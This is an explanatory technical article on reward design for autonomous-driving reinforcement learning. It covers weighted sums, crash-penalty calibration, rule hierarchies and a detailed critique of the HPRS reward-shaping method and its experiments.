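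The right encoding for a habit, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, depends on whether it is a hint for learning or a lasting preference. Suppose a car moves 1 m off centre to pass a cyclist, stays there for 50 steps and moves back. If the habit is a hint, the designer can use potential-based shaping, with minus the distance from the centre as the potential. At γ = 1, the car loses 1 point on the way out and regains it on the way back. This leaves the best policy unchanged, so shaping can't express a lasting preference. For that, the designer needs an ordinary penalty at every step, which adds up to about 50 points for the same manoeuvre. If used for a hint, this penalty would keep influencing the policy after the hint had stopped being useful.

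A practical test is whether anyone would object to a car that ignored the habit but was equally safe, punctual and smooth. On an empty road, probably few people would mind a car driving 40 cm off centre. In traffic, other drivers might, because they rely on shared conventions.

Policies don't necessarily learn such conventions by themselves. In 63 test scenarios, Sisask and colleagues had one car approach a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approach on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases, although a human driver would expect the side-road car to wait. The reward had no term for giving way at the line, and two copies of the same policy can avoid each other under either convention.

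*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same general problem, that pure self-play can produce effective conventions that are incompatible with people. The paper's remedy is to add a small amount of human driving data. This data can teach a policy what other drivers expect, but it is weaker evidence of what passengers want. Karagulle and colleagues note that drivers tend to want a self-driving car to drive differently from how they drive themselves.

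## Can a weighted sum keep safety first?

A designer who has scores for safety, progress and comfort still has to combine them into one reward. The usual way is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ · safety + w₂ · progress + w₃ · comfort

Recent systems still use a weighted sum. In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026), a learned policy guides several cars through a junction, and its reward has five terms. The researchers tuned the weights over repeated training runs, giving priority to safety, then to completing the task, then to efficient traffic.

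A weighted sum lets enough progress make up for a crash, so it doesn't rank safety strictly above progress. If a crash loses 10 points and each metre of progress earns 1, eleven metres of progress outweigh a crash. Whether the car ever has to choose between avoiding a crash and going eleven metres further depends on the road.

### A blocked road

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in which a weighted sum fails. A stationary obstacle blocks the only way to the destination. A human driver would wait as long as necessary, but a learned policy may drive into the obstacle because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for crashing.

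For example, suppose the car loses 0.05 points for every step it spends on the road and 1 point for a crash, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, waiting forever costs

0.05 + 0.05γ + 0.05γ² + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5

while crashing immediately costs 1. If the car needs k steps to reach the obstacle, crashing costs 5 − 4 · 0.99ᵏ in total. This is below 5 for every k and lowest at k = 0, so the best policy is to crash as soon as possible. Even a short wait is too expensive. If there is no bonus for arriving, waiting 23 steps (2.3 seconds at ten steps a second) already costs more than the crash.

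Raising the crash penalty above 5 fixes this example, but the threshold depends on the other settings. At γ = 0.999, the total penalty for waiting forever is 50, and doubling the per-step waiting penalty doubles the threshold. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that better weights may reduce the problem but not fully solve it, because a penalty applied only at the moment of collision doesn't account for the risky actions leading up to it.

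Some designers replace the fixed weights with a list of cases, each with its own reward, and could add a case for blocked roads. In their earlier review, Abouelazm and colleagues noted that such lists require a lot of expert knowledge and become unmanageable in realistic traffic.

### Comparing a crash with a parked car

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published rewards for flaws of this kind. Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 and reconstructed ten of the rewards in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the undiscounted return of three trips: one that succeeds, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

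Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return to a drive that was certain to crash than to leaving the car parked, though presumably everyone would rather leave it parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The table shows four of the nine rewards.

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
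| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Junction with a clear view | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |

In the roundabout task, a car driving at 5 m/s earns almost 5 points every tenth of a second and a crash subtracts 10, so a crash cancels out only about two tenths of a second of driving. The first two rewards share a basic flaw, in that the reward for progress grows with the length of the trip while the crash penalty stays the same.

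### The crash risk at which driving breaks even

The last two rewards in the table put the three trips in the right order, but the order doesn't show how much risk they allow. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the success probability p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

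They then converted p into a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) · route length

Here p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and 0.5 is the fraction of the route the car covers before crashing.

For the junction, p is 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. Driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of its trips. The route is only about 20 m long, so this comes to one collision every 0.11 km. For the crowd task, p is 0.962 and the route is 40 m, which gives one collision every 1.02 km. (The paper prints −515.71 as the crash return for this task, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but its value of p includes it.)

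Knox and colleagues used drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 as a benchmark. They took the crash risk for that age group, which has the most collisions per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to account for drunkenness. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this. Under the strictest, for the crowd task, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would still score higher by driving than by parking.

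The comparison is rough because the simulated routes were often short and difficult, while human crash rates include long stretches of easy road. But a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. For the junction reward to match the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers, its crash penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

A low crash penalty doesn't necessarily produce a dangerous policy. If the car can avoid crashes without losing time or comfort, the best policy avoids them at any penalty above zero. The size of the penalty matters when avoiding a crash means losing time or comfort, as on the blocked road.

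Newer rewards can fail the test too. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives each simulated car 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road. Episodes continue after a collision, so without discounting, a car that hits another one and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, while a parked car scores 0. The reward therefore ranks a policy that has one collision on every trip above one that never drives.

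### Hints among the weights

Many of the sums also included hints about how to drive, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the lane centre or for overtaking. Of the eight they examined closely, only two acknowledged the shaping, and none separated it from the true reward or used a method that preserves the best policy, such as potential-based shaping.

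A hint trades off against safety like any other term in the sum. One reward penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The racing-game researchers reported that their cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them near the centre of the track.

Knox and colleagues distinguish this from a trade-off between outcomes that people actually want. Saving fuel can also conflict with avoiding a collision, but correct weights make the value of the fuel negligible by comparison. When a policy gives up a real outcome to collect more reward from a hint, the extra reward benefits nobody.

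But finding correct weights is difficult. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way may work only for the algorithm, training time and situations the team tried.

One alternative is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued the prevention of one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. Another is to ask people to choose between outcomes. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives the terms from stated objectives and then uses people's choices to narrow down the weights.

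### Do heavy penalties stop the car from moving?

The main objection to a realistic crash penalty is that the car may never learn to drive. If an untrained policy crashes on half its trips through the junction, its average return is −4.65, compared with −1 for staying parked. The algorithm therefore learns to stay parked and gets no more practice. With a crash penalty of 180,000, driving would have a higher average return than staying parked only if the car crashed on fewer than about one trip in 100,000.

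Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they don't think it justifies a lenient reward, because the acceptable risk is part of the task and shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small crash penalty that rises to its true value as the policy improves. The low early penalty is then temporary shaping and doesn't affect the final objective.

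They didn't test this proposal, but *CORAL* (2026) uses a similar schedule for city driving. Its weights change between training stages. The penalty for running a red light starts in the second stage and increases gradually during that stage. The bonus for reaching the destination also grows with each stage, which partly offsets the stricter penalty.

Some evidence suggests that a higher safety weight can make a policy worse. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trains a car to recover from a skid while avoiding an obstacle. With the chosen weights, the car succeeded 81.8% of the time. Raising the safety weight lowered the success rate, possibly because the policy became too cautious. Reducing the weight on progress also lowered it. Each variant had only 100 test episodes, so small differences could be due to chance.

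A higher penalty may also fail to widen the safety margin. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a policy had to reach a goal without hitting pillars. The researchers raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs for each. Neither increase produced as much clearance as a reward term based on distance to the pillars. The researchers couldn't rule out that a larger penalty would work, but it might outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. A collision penalty is zero whether the policy misses a pillar by a millimetre or a metre, so it gives no direct incentive to stay further away.

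### When do weights reproduce a strict order?

In one special case, a weighted sum does give strict priority to safety. Suppose each rule has a score of 1 if the trajectory satisfies it and 0 otherwise, and the rules are numbered from most to least important. Trajectories A and B agree on every rule before rule k, which A satisfies and B violates. A gains wₖ from this rule. The most B can gain from the remaining rules is the sum of their weights, so A always scores higher if

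wₖ > wₖ₊₁ + wₖ₊₂ + … + w_N

where N is the number of rules. If this fails for some k, a trajectory that satisfies only the less important rules can tie with or beat one that satisfies only rule k. The weights therefore reproduce the order for every possible combination of scores exactly when each weight exceeds the sum of all the lower ones.

The weights 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) uses them to rank trajectories under three rules, from 1 (all satisfied) to 8 (none satisfied). Its reward instead uses powers of a number slightly above 2. With 2.01 and three rules, the weights are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. The extra 0.01 leaves room for a small term that breaks ties by average robustness.

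Such weights grow quickly. If each weight is double the next, as with 4, 2 and 1, nuTonomy's 15 production rules in a strict order would need a top weight 16,384 times the lowest. For 200 rules the ratio would be about 8 × 10⁵⁹, and standard computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, would lose the less important rules altogether.

The program also has to score each rule once per trajectory. If it instead adds 1 for comfort at every step, five comfortable steps outweigh a collision weighted 4.

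Veer and colleagues' planner improves trajectories by following the slope of the reward, but a yes-or-no score has no slope. They therefore replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep, smooth curve, which brings back trade-offs near the boundary. With their settings for two rules and margins scaled between −1 and 1, a trajectory that satisfies the first rule by 0.02 and violates the second by 0.5 scores about 2.4. One that violates the first by 0.02 and satisfies the second by 0.5 scores about 3.7, although it should rank lower.

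A single strict boundary is easier to enforce. If safety is yes-or-no and the other rewards have a limited total, a safety bonus larger than that total is enough to keep safety first. *RefineDrive* (2026) gives such a bonus to every trajectory that meets its hard safety conditions, and rewards progress only for those trajectories. A continuous safety score also distinguishes near misses from serious failures among unsafe trajectories, but it can't make an unsafe trajectory rank above a safe one.

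#### Continuous scores

The condition on weights no longer works when scores measure the size of a violation. Suppose the safety penalty is the shortfall from a required clearance, in metres, with a weight of 1,000, and the comfort penalty has a weight of 1. Trajectory A keeps the full clearance and has a comfort penalty of 2. Trajectory B is 1 mm too close and has no comfort penalty. A's total penalty is 2 and B's is 1, so the weighted sum ranks B first, although a strict order puts A first.

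A weight of 10,000 puts this pair in the right order but fails when the shortfall is 0.1 mm. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) states the general result that the weight needed depends on which two trajectories are compared, and that usually no finite weight works for every pair.

For planning, it may be enough to get the best trajectory right, even if some of the others are in the wrong order. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, worked out when a weighted sum achieves this for a class of planning problems. The answer depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose a car gains 1 point for each extra metre per second:

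- **Proportional penalty.** The car loses w points for each metre per second above the speed limit. For any w above 1, the best speed is exactly the limit.
- **Squared penalty.** The car loses w times the square of the excess. The best speed is always 1/(2w) above the limit. That is 0.5 m/s for w = 1 and 0.005 m/s for w = 100, but never zero.

Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that squared penalties have this problem whenever a rule stops the car from improving its performance score. Proportional penalties can work, but spacing the weights far apart doesn't guarantee it. Planners often make each weight much larger than the next, for example in the ratio 100:10:1 for safety, law and comfort. In driving data, the comfort weight sometimes had to be at least about 89 to outweigh the performance score, but the weights chosen in this ratio set it at only 10. In nine of the eleven scenario types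 the researchers could calibrate, suitable weights were nearly equal.

In simulated driving with a 25-rule rulebook, no single set of those weights was valid at every sampled moment of an episode. A planner can recalculate its weights or fall back on a slower method, but fixed weights in a reinforcement learning reward have to work in every situation in training. The proofs don't extend directly to that harder setting.

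#### Averages over chance outcomes

Even yes-or-no scores can fail to keep safety first when the algorithm averages over episodes. With weights of 4 for safety, 2 for arriving and 1 for smoothness, a cautious policy that is always safe and smooth but never arrives scores 5. A bolder policy satisfies all three rules in 90% of episodes, but crashes and satisfies none in the other 10%. Its average score is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the algorithm prefers it to the cautious policy.

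The safety weight has to exceed 17 to reverse this result. If the bolder policy crashes in only 1% of episodes, the weight has to exceed 197. The required weight grows without limit as the crash risk approaches zero.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, start from a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe option. This breaks the continuity axiom, so no single reward can express it. They build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences which satisfy the other classical axioms, but not continuity, correspond to a list of numbers compared in order. With one unsafe outcome, two numbers are enough. The policy first maximises the probability of staying safe, then uses expected return to choose between equally safe options.

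Taken literally, this rule would keep a car parked whenever driving added any risk. Knox and colleagues instead assume that people accept some risk of a crash in exchange for getting somewhere, and ask whether the reward reflects the right amount. If designers can name an acceptable crash rate, they can express it with a weighted sum, though the penalty may be so large that the policy is hard to train. Ruling out any trade-off requires a different formulation.

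### Ordered levels with a risk term

Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 reward keeps the weighted sum but gives it more structure. They arrange the requirements in levels, in the style of a rulebook, and scale each term to a similar range:

| Level | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| End of episode | Arrival, collision or leaving the road | 50 |
| 0 | Breaking a traffic rule | 1 |
| 1 | Progress along the route | 1 |
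| 1* | Risk from nearby vehicles and obstacles | 1 |
| 2 | Desired speed and position in the lane | 0.25 |
| 3 | Acceleration, steering rate and jerk | 0.0625 |

From level 1 down, each level has a quarter of the weight of the one above. When the episode ends in an arrival, a collision or an exit from the road, only that event counts. The penalty for a collision is between 25 and 50 points, depending on the car's speed, so braking before an unavoidable crash still reduces it.

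The risk term penalises the car before it hits anything. It uses safe distances adapted from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the worst-case braking model, and a fixed minimum clearance. When the car follows another, the penalty is 1 at contact, about 0.8 at half the desired gap and 0.06 at the full gap. For vehicles on crossing paths, the dynamic part of the penalty depends on the time to collision. If several vehicles are nearby, only the most dangerous one counts towards the penalty.

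Running out of time carries no penalty, because a car may need to wait a long time at a junction. A stationary car does lose 0.125 points per step for being below its desired speed. At γ = 0.99, a car that waits forever behind an obstacle loses a discounted total of 12.5 points, less than the 25 for even the gentlest collision, so the car waits. At any γ above 0.995, it would lose more by waiting forever than by that collision.

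Rulebooks often rank progress last, since every other rule matters more than arriving quickly. Abouelazm and colleagues rank it near the top because in a weighted sum the lowest-ranked rule also gets the lowest weight, and the policy might then learn never to move. If progress had the weight of comfort, driving at the desired 4 m/s would earn only about 0.04 points per step, and even a slight risk penalty would outweigh it. In a strict order, progress can rank last and still determine the choice between options that are equally good on every other rule.

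They tested the reward in CARLA at junctions that had no traffic lights and were not used in training. They compared it with reduced versions of itself, not with rewards from other papers. The table averages the results over three traffic densities.

| Reward | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and progress | 27.3% | 53.3% | 19.2% |
| The same, plus driving style and comfort | 48.6% | 50.7% | 0.1% |
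| The same, plus the risk term | 60.7% | 29.6% | 9.7% |

The paper reports 21% fewer collisions on average, which matches the difference between the last two rows in percentage points. In relative terms, the risk term reduced collisions by about 42%.

But the share of cars leaving the road rose from almost none to nearly one in ten, which offset part of this improvement. The reward deducts the full 50 points for leaving the road, at least as much as for any collision. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the increase seen in dense traffic as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. The total failure rate, counting both collisions and cars leaving the road, fell from 50.8% to 39.3%.

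The last two rewards differ only in the risk term, so the experiment supports penalising risk before a collision. It doesn't test whether the shrinking weights work better than hand-tuned ones. In the densest traffic, the car with the full reward still collided in 38.8% of episodes.

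## Can a reward be derived automatically from the three classes?

Tuning weights by hand takes many rounds of trial and error, and the result may suit only one task. Berducci and colleagues' method, *hierarchical potential-based reward shaping* (HPRS), instead calculates the reward automatically from the sorted requirements. The designer writes each requirement with "ensure", "achieve", "conquer" or "encourage", and a program works out the priorities from these operators.

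### From requirements to reward

HPRS first gives every requirement a score between 0 and 1 in the current state. A safety condition scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. A goal or preference also scores 1 if it holds, but otherwise its score falls gradually:

score = 1 − shortfall / largest possible shortfall

The race car's goal is a lap progress of 1, so its score for this goal is the fraction of the lap it has driven. The 2021 draft by Berducci and colleagues sets the minimum speed at 2 m/s. A car driving at 1.5 m/s is 0.5 m/s too slow, and a stationary car is 2 m/s too slow, so the speed score at 1.5 m/s is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

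The program then multiplies each score by the scores of all the requirements ranked above it and adds up the results. With S for the wall condition, T for the lap and C₁ to C₅ for the preferences, the sum is

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅)

Ψ is the potential of the state. For the race car it takes these values:

| State | Calculation | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| At the start line | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1 |
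| Half a lap done, all preferences met | 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 | 4 |
| Lap finished, all preferences met | 1 + 1 + 5 | 7 |
| Touching a wall | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

Finally, the program adds the change in potential to a simple goal reward R, which is 1 in any state where the goal's predicate holds and 0 elsewhere:

reward = R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)

The car now gets feedback at every step. Each extra 1% of the lap earns 0.06 points if the car meets all five preferences and 0.02 if it meets only one.

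Because the preferences are multiplied by lap progress, their weight grows during the episode, although nobody specified that it should. When the car has driven a tenth of the lap, the five preferences together are worth at most 0.5 points, and at nine tenths they are worth up to 4.5. The same jerk of the steering wheel therefore lowers the potential nine times as much at the later point.

A car that touches a wall loses all its points, however far it has come. The rule is less strict in tasks with several safety conditions, because each condition adds its own score to the sum. In the car-following task, a car that hits the leader but not the wall keeps 1 point out of a possible 7. Safety scores are yes-or-no, so the safety term stays the same until the car touches the wall. As the car approaches the wall, only the preference for the centre of the track lowers the reward.

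### Does the best policy stay the same?

Berducci and colleagues state that the best policy under the HPRS reward is also a best policy under the goal reward R alone, and they prove this for γ = 1. The proof takes each action's optimal Q-value, which is the best return achievable after that action, and subtracts the potential of the current state. The results satisfy the equation that defines optimal Q-values for the HPRS reward. Subtracting the same amount from the value of every action in a state doesn't change which action is best.

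This argument holds only if the final state has zero potential, a condition that Grześ identified. No reward follows the last step, so the future is worth 0 under both the original and the shaped reward. But the proof requires it to be worth 0 − Ψ(final state) under the shaped reward. These values match only if Ψ(final state) is 0, and the HPRS formula gives a perfect finish a potential of 7.

A designer can set the final potential to zero or keep it. From the definitions, with γ = 1 and a potential of 1 at the start line, the total return is R − 1 if the final potential is set to zero and R + Ψ(final state) − 1 if it is kept. The calculation credits the timed-out car with all five preferences, which is generous because a stopped car breaks the minimum speed.

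| Outcome | Final potential set to 0 | Final potential kept |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect lap | 0 | 7 |
| Time runs out at half a lap | −1 | 3 |
| Crash | −1 | −1 |
| Policy A: 99% perfect laps, 1% crashes | −0.01 | 6.92 |
| Policy B: 97% perfect laps, 3% timeouts | −0.03 | 6.88 |

If the final potential is zero, the theorem holds, but the reward no longer expresses the three classes. A smooth lap and a jerky lap both return 0, so the preferences can't affect which policy is best. A crash and a timeout both return −1, so the reward doesn't rank safety above the goal. The best policy is the one that completes the lap most often, and the potential only helps the algorithm find it.

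**Keeping the final potential** makes a crash worse than a timeout, but the theorem no longer applies. Policy A still scores higher than policy B, although B never crashes. Compared with a perfect lap, a crash loses 8 points and a half-lap timeout loses 4, so one crash counts the same as two such timeouts. Policy B would score higher only if A crashed in more than 1.5% of episodes.

Knox and colleagues' comparison with a parked car is useful here too. A parked car stays at potential 1 and has a return of 0, so driving has a higher expected return than parking whenever the chance of a perfect lap is above one in eight, even if the car crashes in every other episode.

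Keeping the final potential can also put preferences above the goal. Suppose a car stops for good after four fifths of the lap, meeting every preference except the minimum speed. Its final potential is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, for a return of 4. A second car finishes the lap at full speed, with every preference except the minimum speed at its worst value. Its final potential is 3, and its return is also 3, including the point for finishing. The designer ranked the goal above the preferences, so the second car should have the higher return.

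Only the last state affects these totals, so comfort during the rest of the lap doesn't count. A car that swings its wheels from side to side until just before the finish line still gets 7.

### The missing discount

All of this assumes γ = 1, but the experiments used γ = 0.99. The draft lists that value for its five tasks and the journal version for all eight. For a discounted return, the shaping term should be γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s). *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), which trains a humanoid robot to run, uses this standard form. Both versions of the HPRS paper print the term without γ, and the two differ by

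(Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)) − (γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)) = (1 − γ)·Ψ(s′)

At γ = 0.99, the printed formula therefore adds an extra 0.01 times the potential at every step. This bonus doesn't cancel over the episode, so it acts as an ordinary reward for being in a good state and changes which policy is best.

The table shows the effect on a 100-step lap with steady progress when the final potential is kept. In the second row, gentle steering and smooth commands score 0 until just before the finish line.

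| Episode | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.99, printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect lap | 7 | 4.17 |
| Rough steering until just before the line | 7 | 3.65 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect driving, then a crash just before the line | −1 | 1.22 |

The bonus has one welcome consequence. Comfort during the lap now counts, so the smooth lap beats the rough one, as the designer intended.

The last row shows a problem, because crashing near the finish scores higher than staying parked. The car collects points for progress early and loses them in the crash, when discounting has shrunk the loss. On the laboratory's longer track of 51.65 m, a car driving at the minimum speed would score about 0.6 points more than a parked one even if it crashed halfway round. If the shaping term included γ, a crash would return −1 in all these cases, slightly less than parking.

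A car that can finish safely still does best by finishing. The flaw would matter if the car had to choose between a probable late crash and not driving at all.

These returns are calculated from the published definitions, not measured. A program can handle the last step or the discount differently from the formula in its paper, which would change the returns. The proof for γ = 1 still doesn't cover training with the printed formula at γ = 0.99.

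### How the experiments compared the rewards

Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS on eight simulated tasks. Two are driving tasks, one alone on the track and one behind a leading car. The others are a cart-pole with a low obstacle, a lunar lander that has to steer around an obstacle, a two-legged walker on flat ground and on difficult ground, and two more complex robots that have to walk to a target, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid.

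They compared it with five other rewards:

- the expert reward that came with each environment
- a weighted sum that gives every requirement a weight of 1
- a weighted sum with weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the goal and 0.25 for preferences
- truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), which scores the robustness of the whole episode
- bounded horizon nominal robustness (BHNR), which scores a sliding window

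The team trained agents on six of the tasks with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, for 1 to 3 million steps. For the ant and the humanoid, they used proximal policy optimization, another standard algorithm, for 130 and 260 million steps respectively. On the first six tasks, they tuned soft actor-critic's settings with the expert reward and kept those settings for all the other rewards, which if anything favored the expert reward.

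The team trained ten policies for each combination of task and reward, each with a different random seed, and tested every policy in 50 episodes, for 500 episodes per combination. Episodes from the same policy are not independent evidence about the reward. A single training run that fails completely lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points.

The team tracked training progress with its separate evaluation measure, which gives 1 point for safety, 0.5 for the goal and up to 0.25 for preferences. They prove that the measure's ranking of any two episodes agrees with the order of the classes.

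The proof doesn't apply to averages. If comfort is ignored, policies A and B from the earlier table both average 1.485, even though only A ever crashes. The success rates for each class, which the team also published, do distinguish the two policies.

### Success rates

The table gives the share of test episodes in which the policy met all its safety conditions and reached the goal.

| Task | HPRS | Expert reward | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | TLTL | BHNR |
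|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 87% | 78% | 90% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Lunar lander | 91% | 72% | 91% | 91% | 0% | 49% |
| Walker, flat ground | 96% | 99% | 40% | 43% | 45% | 0% |
| Walker, difficult ground | 85% | 29% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe driving | 73% | 74% | 69% | 75% | 32% | 0% |
| Following a car | 99% | 97% | 73% | 81% | 12% | 0% |
| Ant | 90% | 96% | 73% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Humanoid | 74% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

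HPRS was the most consistent reward. Its lowest success rate was 73%, while every other reward fell below 30% in at least one task. The clearest result came from the walker on ground with holes and obstacles, where HPRS succeeded in 85% of episodes, compared with 29% for the expert reward and 3% for each of the two weighted sums.

On that terrain, the walker trained with the expert reward avoided falls and collisions in 84% of episodes but usually didn't reach the end. Berducci and colleagues attribute the advantage of HPRS to a more effective learning signal within the training budget, so it is unclear whether the expert reward would catch up with more training.

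The difficult walker accounts for all of HPRS's lead over the expert rewards. Across the eight tasks, HPRS averages 87% and the expert rewards 80%, but without the difficult walker the averages are 87% and 88%. That is still a good result for a reward that nobody designed for the particular task. Ecosyste.ms' *reward_shaping* page, which describes the released code, likewise calls the performance of the two kinds of policy comparable.

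The journal article goes further and says that HPRS comes within 5% of the best method in all the tasks. For reaching the goal safely, this is true of the five tasks in the draft but not of the two robots added in the journal version. HPRS is 6 percentage points behind the expert reward on the ant and 25 behind on the humanoid. The humanoid stayed upright in 99% of episodes with either reward, so the difference is again in reaching the target.

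HPRS does better on those two robots when comfort also counts. The team also multiplied success by the share of preferences met, which gives HPRS 44% on the ant and 28% on the humanoid, compared with 23% on each for the expert reward.

#### Were the weighted sums so bad?

Weighted sums did about as well as HPRS on the cart-pole, the lunar lander and safe driving. In safe driving, the sum with equal weights kept the car off the walls in 99% of episodes and HPRS in 97%. The three rewards also scored similarly when comfort was included, between 32% and 35%. So for one fairly simple task, HPRS may only save the designer from choosing weights.

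On harder tasks the choice of weights mattered, and giving safety more weight didn't always help. The ant stayed upright in 85% of episodes with equal weights and in 94% with decreasing weights, which put less weight on the goal. But its success rate dropped from 73% to 7% because it rarely reached its destination.

HPRS may do better because a fall cancels the credit for progress and comfort as well as safety, whereas in a weighted sum the progress and comfort terms keep their value. This would fit the results on difficult ground, where both weighted sums kept the walker safe in only 6–7% of episodes, but the experiment doesn't test the explanation directly.

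The two logic-based rewards, TLTL and BHNR, did worst. With TLTL, the humanoid stayed upright in 99% of episodes but never reached its target. BHNR was often unsafe as well. Berducci and colleagues attribute this to masking, in which the worst-met requirement hides all the others. They had to reimplement these methods to run them with current software, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee full reproducibility without a common framework.

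### What the preferences changed

Berducci and colleagues tested whether preferences, the lowest class, have any influence by training a second set of policies without them in the reward. They then measured the share of time each preference held. The table shows the results for the driving tasks.

| Preference | In the reward | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe driving** | | |
| Near the centre | 39% | 33% |
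| Above the minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
| Below the maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Gentle steering | 27% | 8% |
| Smooth commands | 70% | 32% |
| **Following a car** | | |
| Gap not too short | 55% | 85% |
| Gap not too long | 90% | 61% |
| Gentle steering | 23% | 15% |
| Smooth commands | 78% | 41% |

Including the preferences raised the share of time they were satisfied by an average of 17 percentage points in safe driving and 11 in following. The walking robots improved too. On difficult ground, for example, the two-legged walker kept its body at a comfortable angle 70% of the time, up from 29%. The published figures for this comparison cover only comfort, so they don't show how the preferences affected safety or success.

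They do show that preferences affected what the policies learned. If the final potentials were zero, the discount matched and training reached an optimal policy, that policy would not need to drive smoothly, because a rough lap would be just as good. The improvement in comfort therefore comes from something outside the guarantee, which could be the 0.01 bonus, the final potentials, or the effect of the guidance on policies that were not yet optimal.

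Two preferences were clearly met less often when the reward included preferences, although Berducci and colleagues conclude that the preferences had a positive effect in every task. The minimum speed held 89% of the time without preferences in the reward and only 48% with them. The follower kept the minimum gap to the car ahead 85% of the time without them and 55% with them, though it stayed within the maximum gap more often.

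The two speed limits don't conflict, since any speed between 2 and 3.5 m/s satisfies both. The car drove too fast most of the time without preferences. When they were included, it almost never drove too fast, but it drove too slowly about half the time.

Part of the reason may be that driving slowly makes it easier to steer gently and change commands smoothly. HPRS doesn't rank preferences against each other, so small gains on two or three of them can outweigh a loss on another.

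The scoring formula may also contribute. In training, the simulated car's top speed varied between 3.5 and 4 m/s. If the designer takes standstill and 4 m/s as the worst possible values, the largest possible violation is 2 m/s for the minimum speed but only 0.5 m/s for the maximum. A car that misses the minimum by 0.1 m/s then scores 0.95, while one that exceeds the maximum by 0.1 m/s scores 0.8, so the same error lowers the score four times as much at the maximum as at the minimum.

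In the team's comfort figures, by contrast, any speed below 2 m/s is a full violation. A car that cruises at 1.9 m/s would get nearly all the reward for this preference but score 0% in the test. The bounds therefore act much like weights, even though the designer never enters any.

A few preferences had almost no effect. The ant and the humanoid almost never stayed above their minimum forward speeds, with or without the preferences. The cart-pole's balance preference held 100% of the time, to the nearest per cent, in both cases.

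### On a real car

The team ran the two driving policies on their one-tenth-scale race cars. For driving alone, they trained on simulated copies of two laboratory tracks, a 21.25 m track with several tight turns and a 51.65 m track with long straights and right-angled bends. They tested on the shorter track. For following, they trained and tested on a 13.5 m circuit.

A simulator never matches the real car exactly, so the training program varied the simulator, a technique called *domain randomisation*. In each episode, it drew new values for how strongly the car responded to steering and speed commands, for the car's top speed, and for the noise in its speed measurement. A policy that works in all these versions is more likely to work on the real car.

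The real car completed a lap smoothly and, in the second task, followed another car at a safe distance. Berducci and colleagues show this in a photograph and a video but don't report the number of attempts or failures, so the tests establish that the policies can work on hardware but not how often they do. Both test tracks were also used in training, so the tests don't show whether the cars could handle an unfamiliar track.

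The team didn't report any real-car tests of the policies trained without preferences, so their results don't show how much the smoother commands helped on the car.

### What the designer still has to supply

Berducci and colleagues released their method as a software library called auto-shaping. The designer lists the requirements, variables and constants in a text file. The library uses this file to infer the order of the classes and calculate the reward at every step, so standard learning algorithms need no changes.

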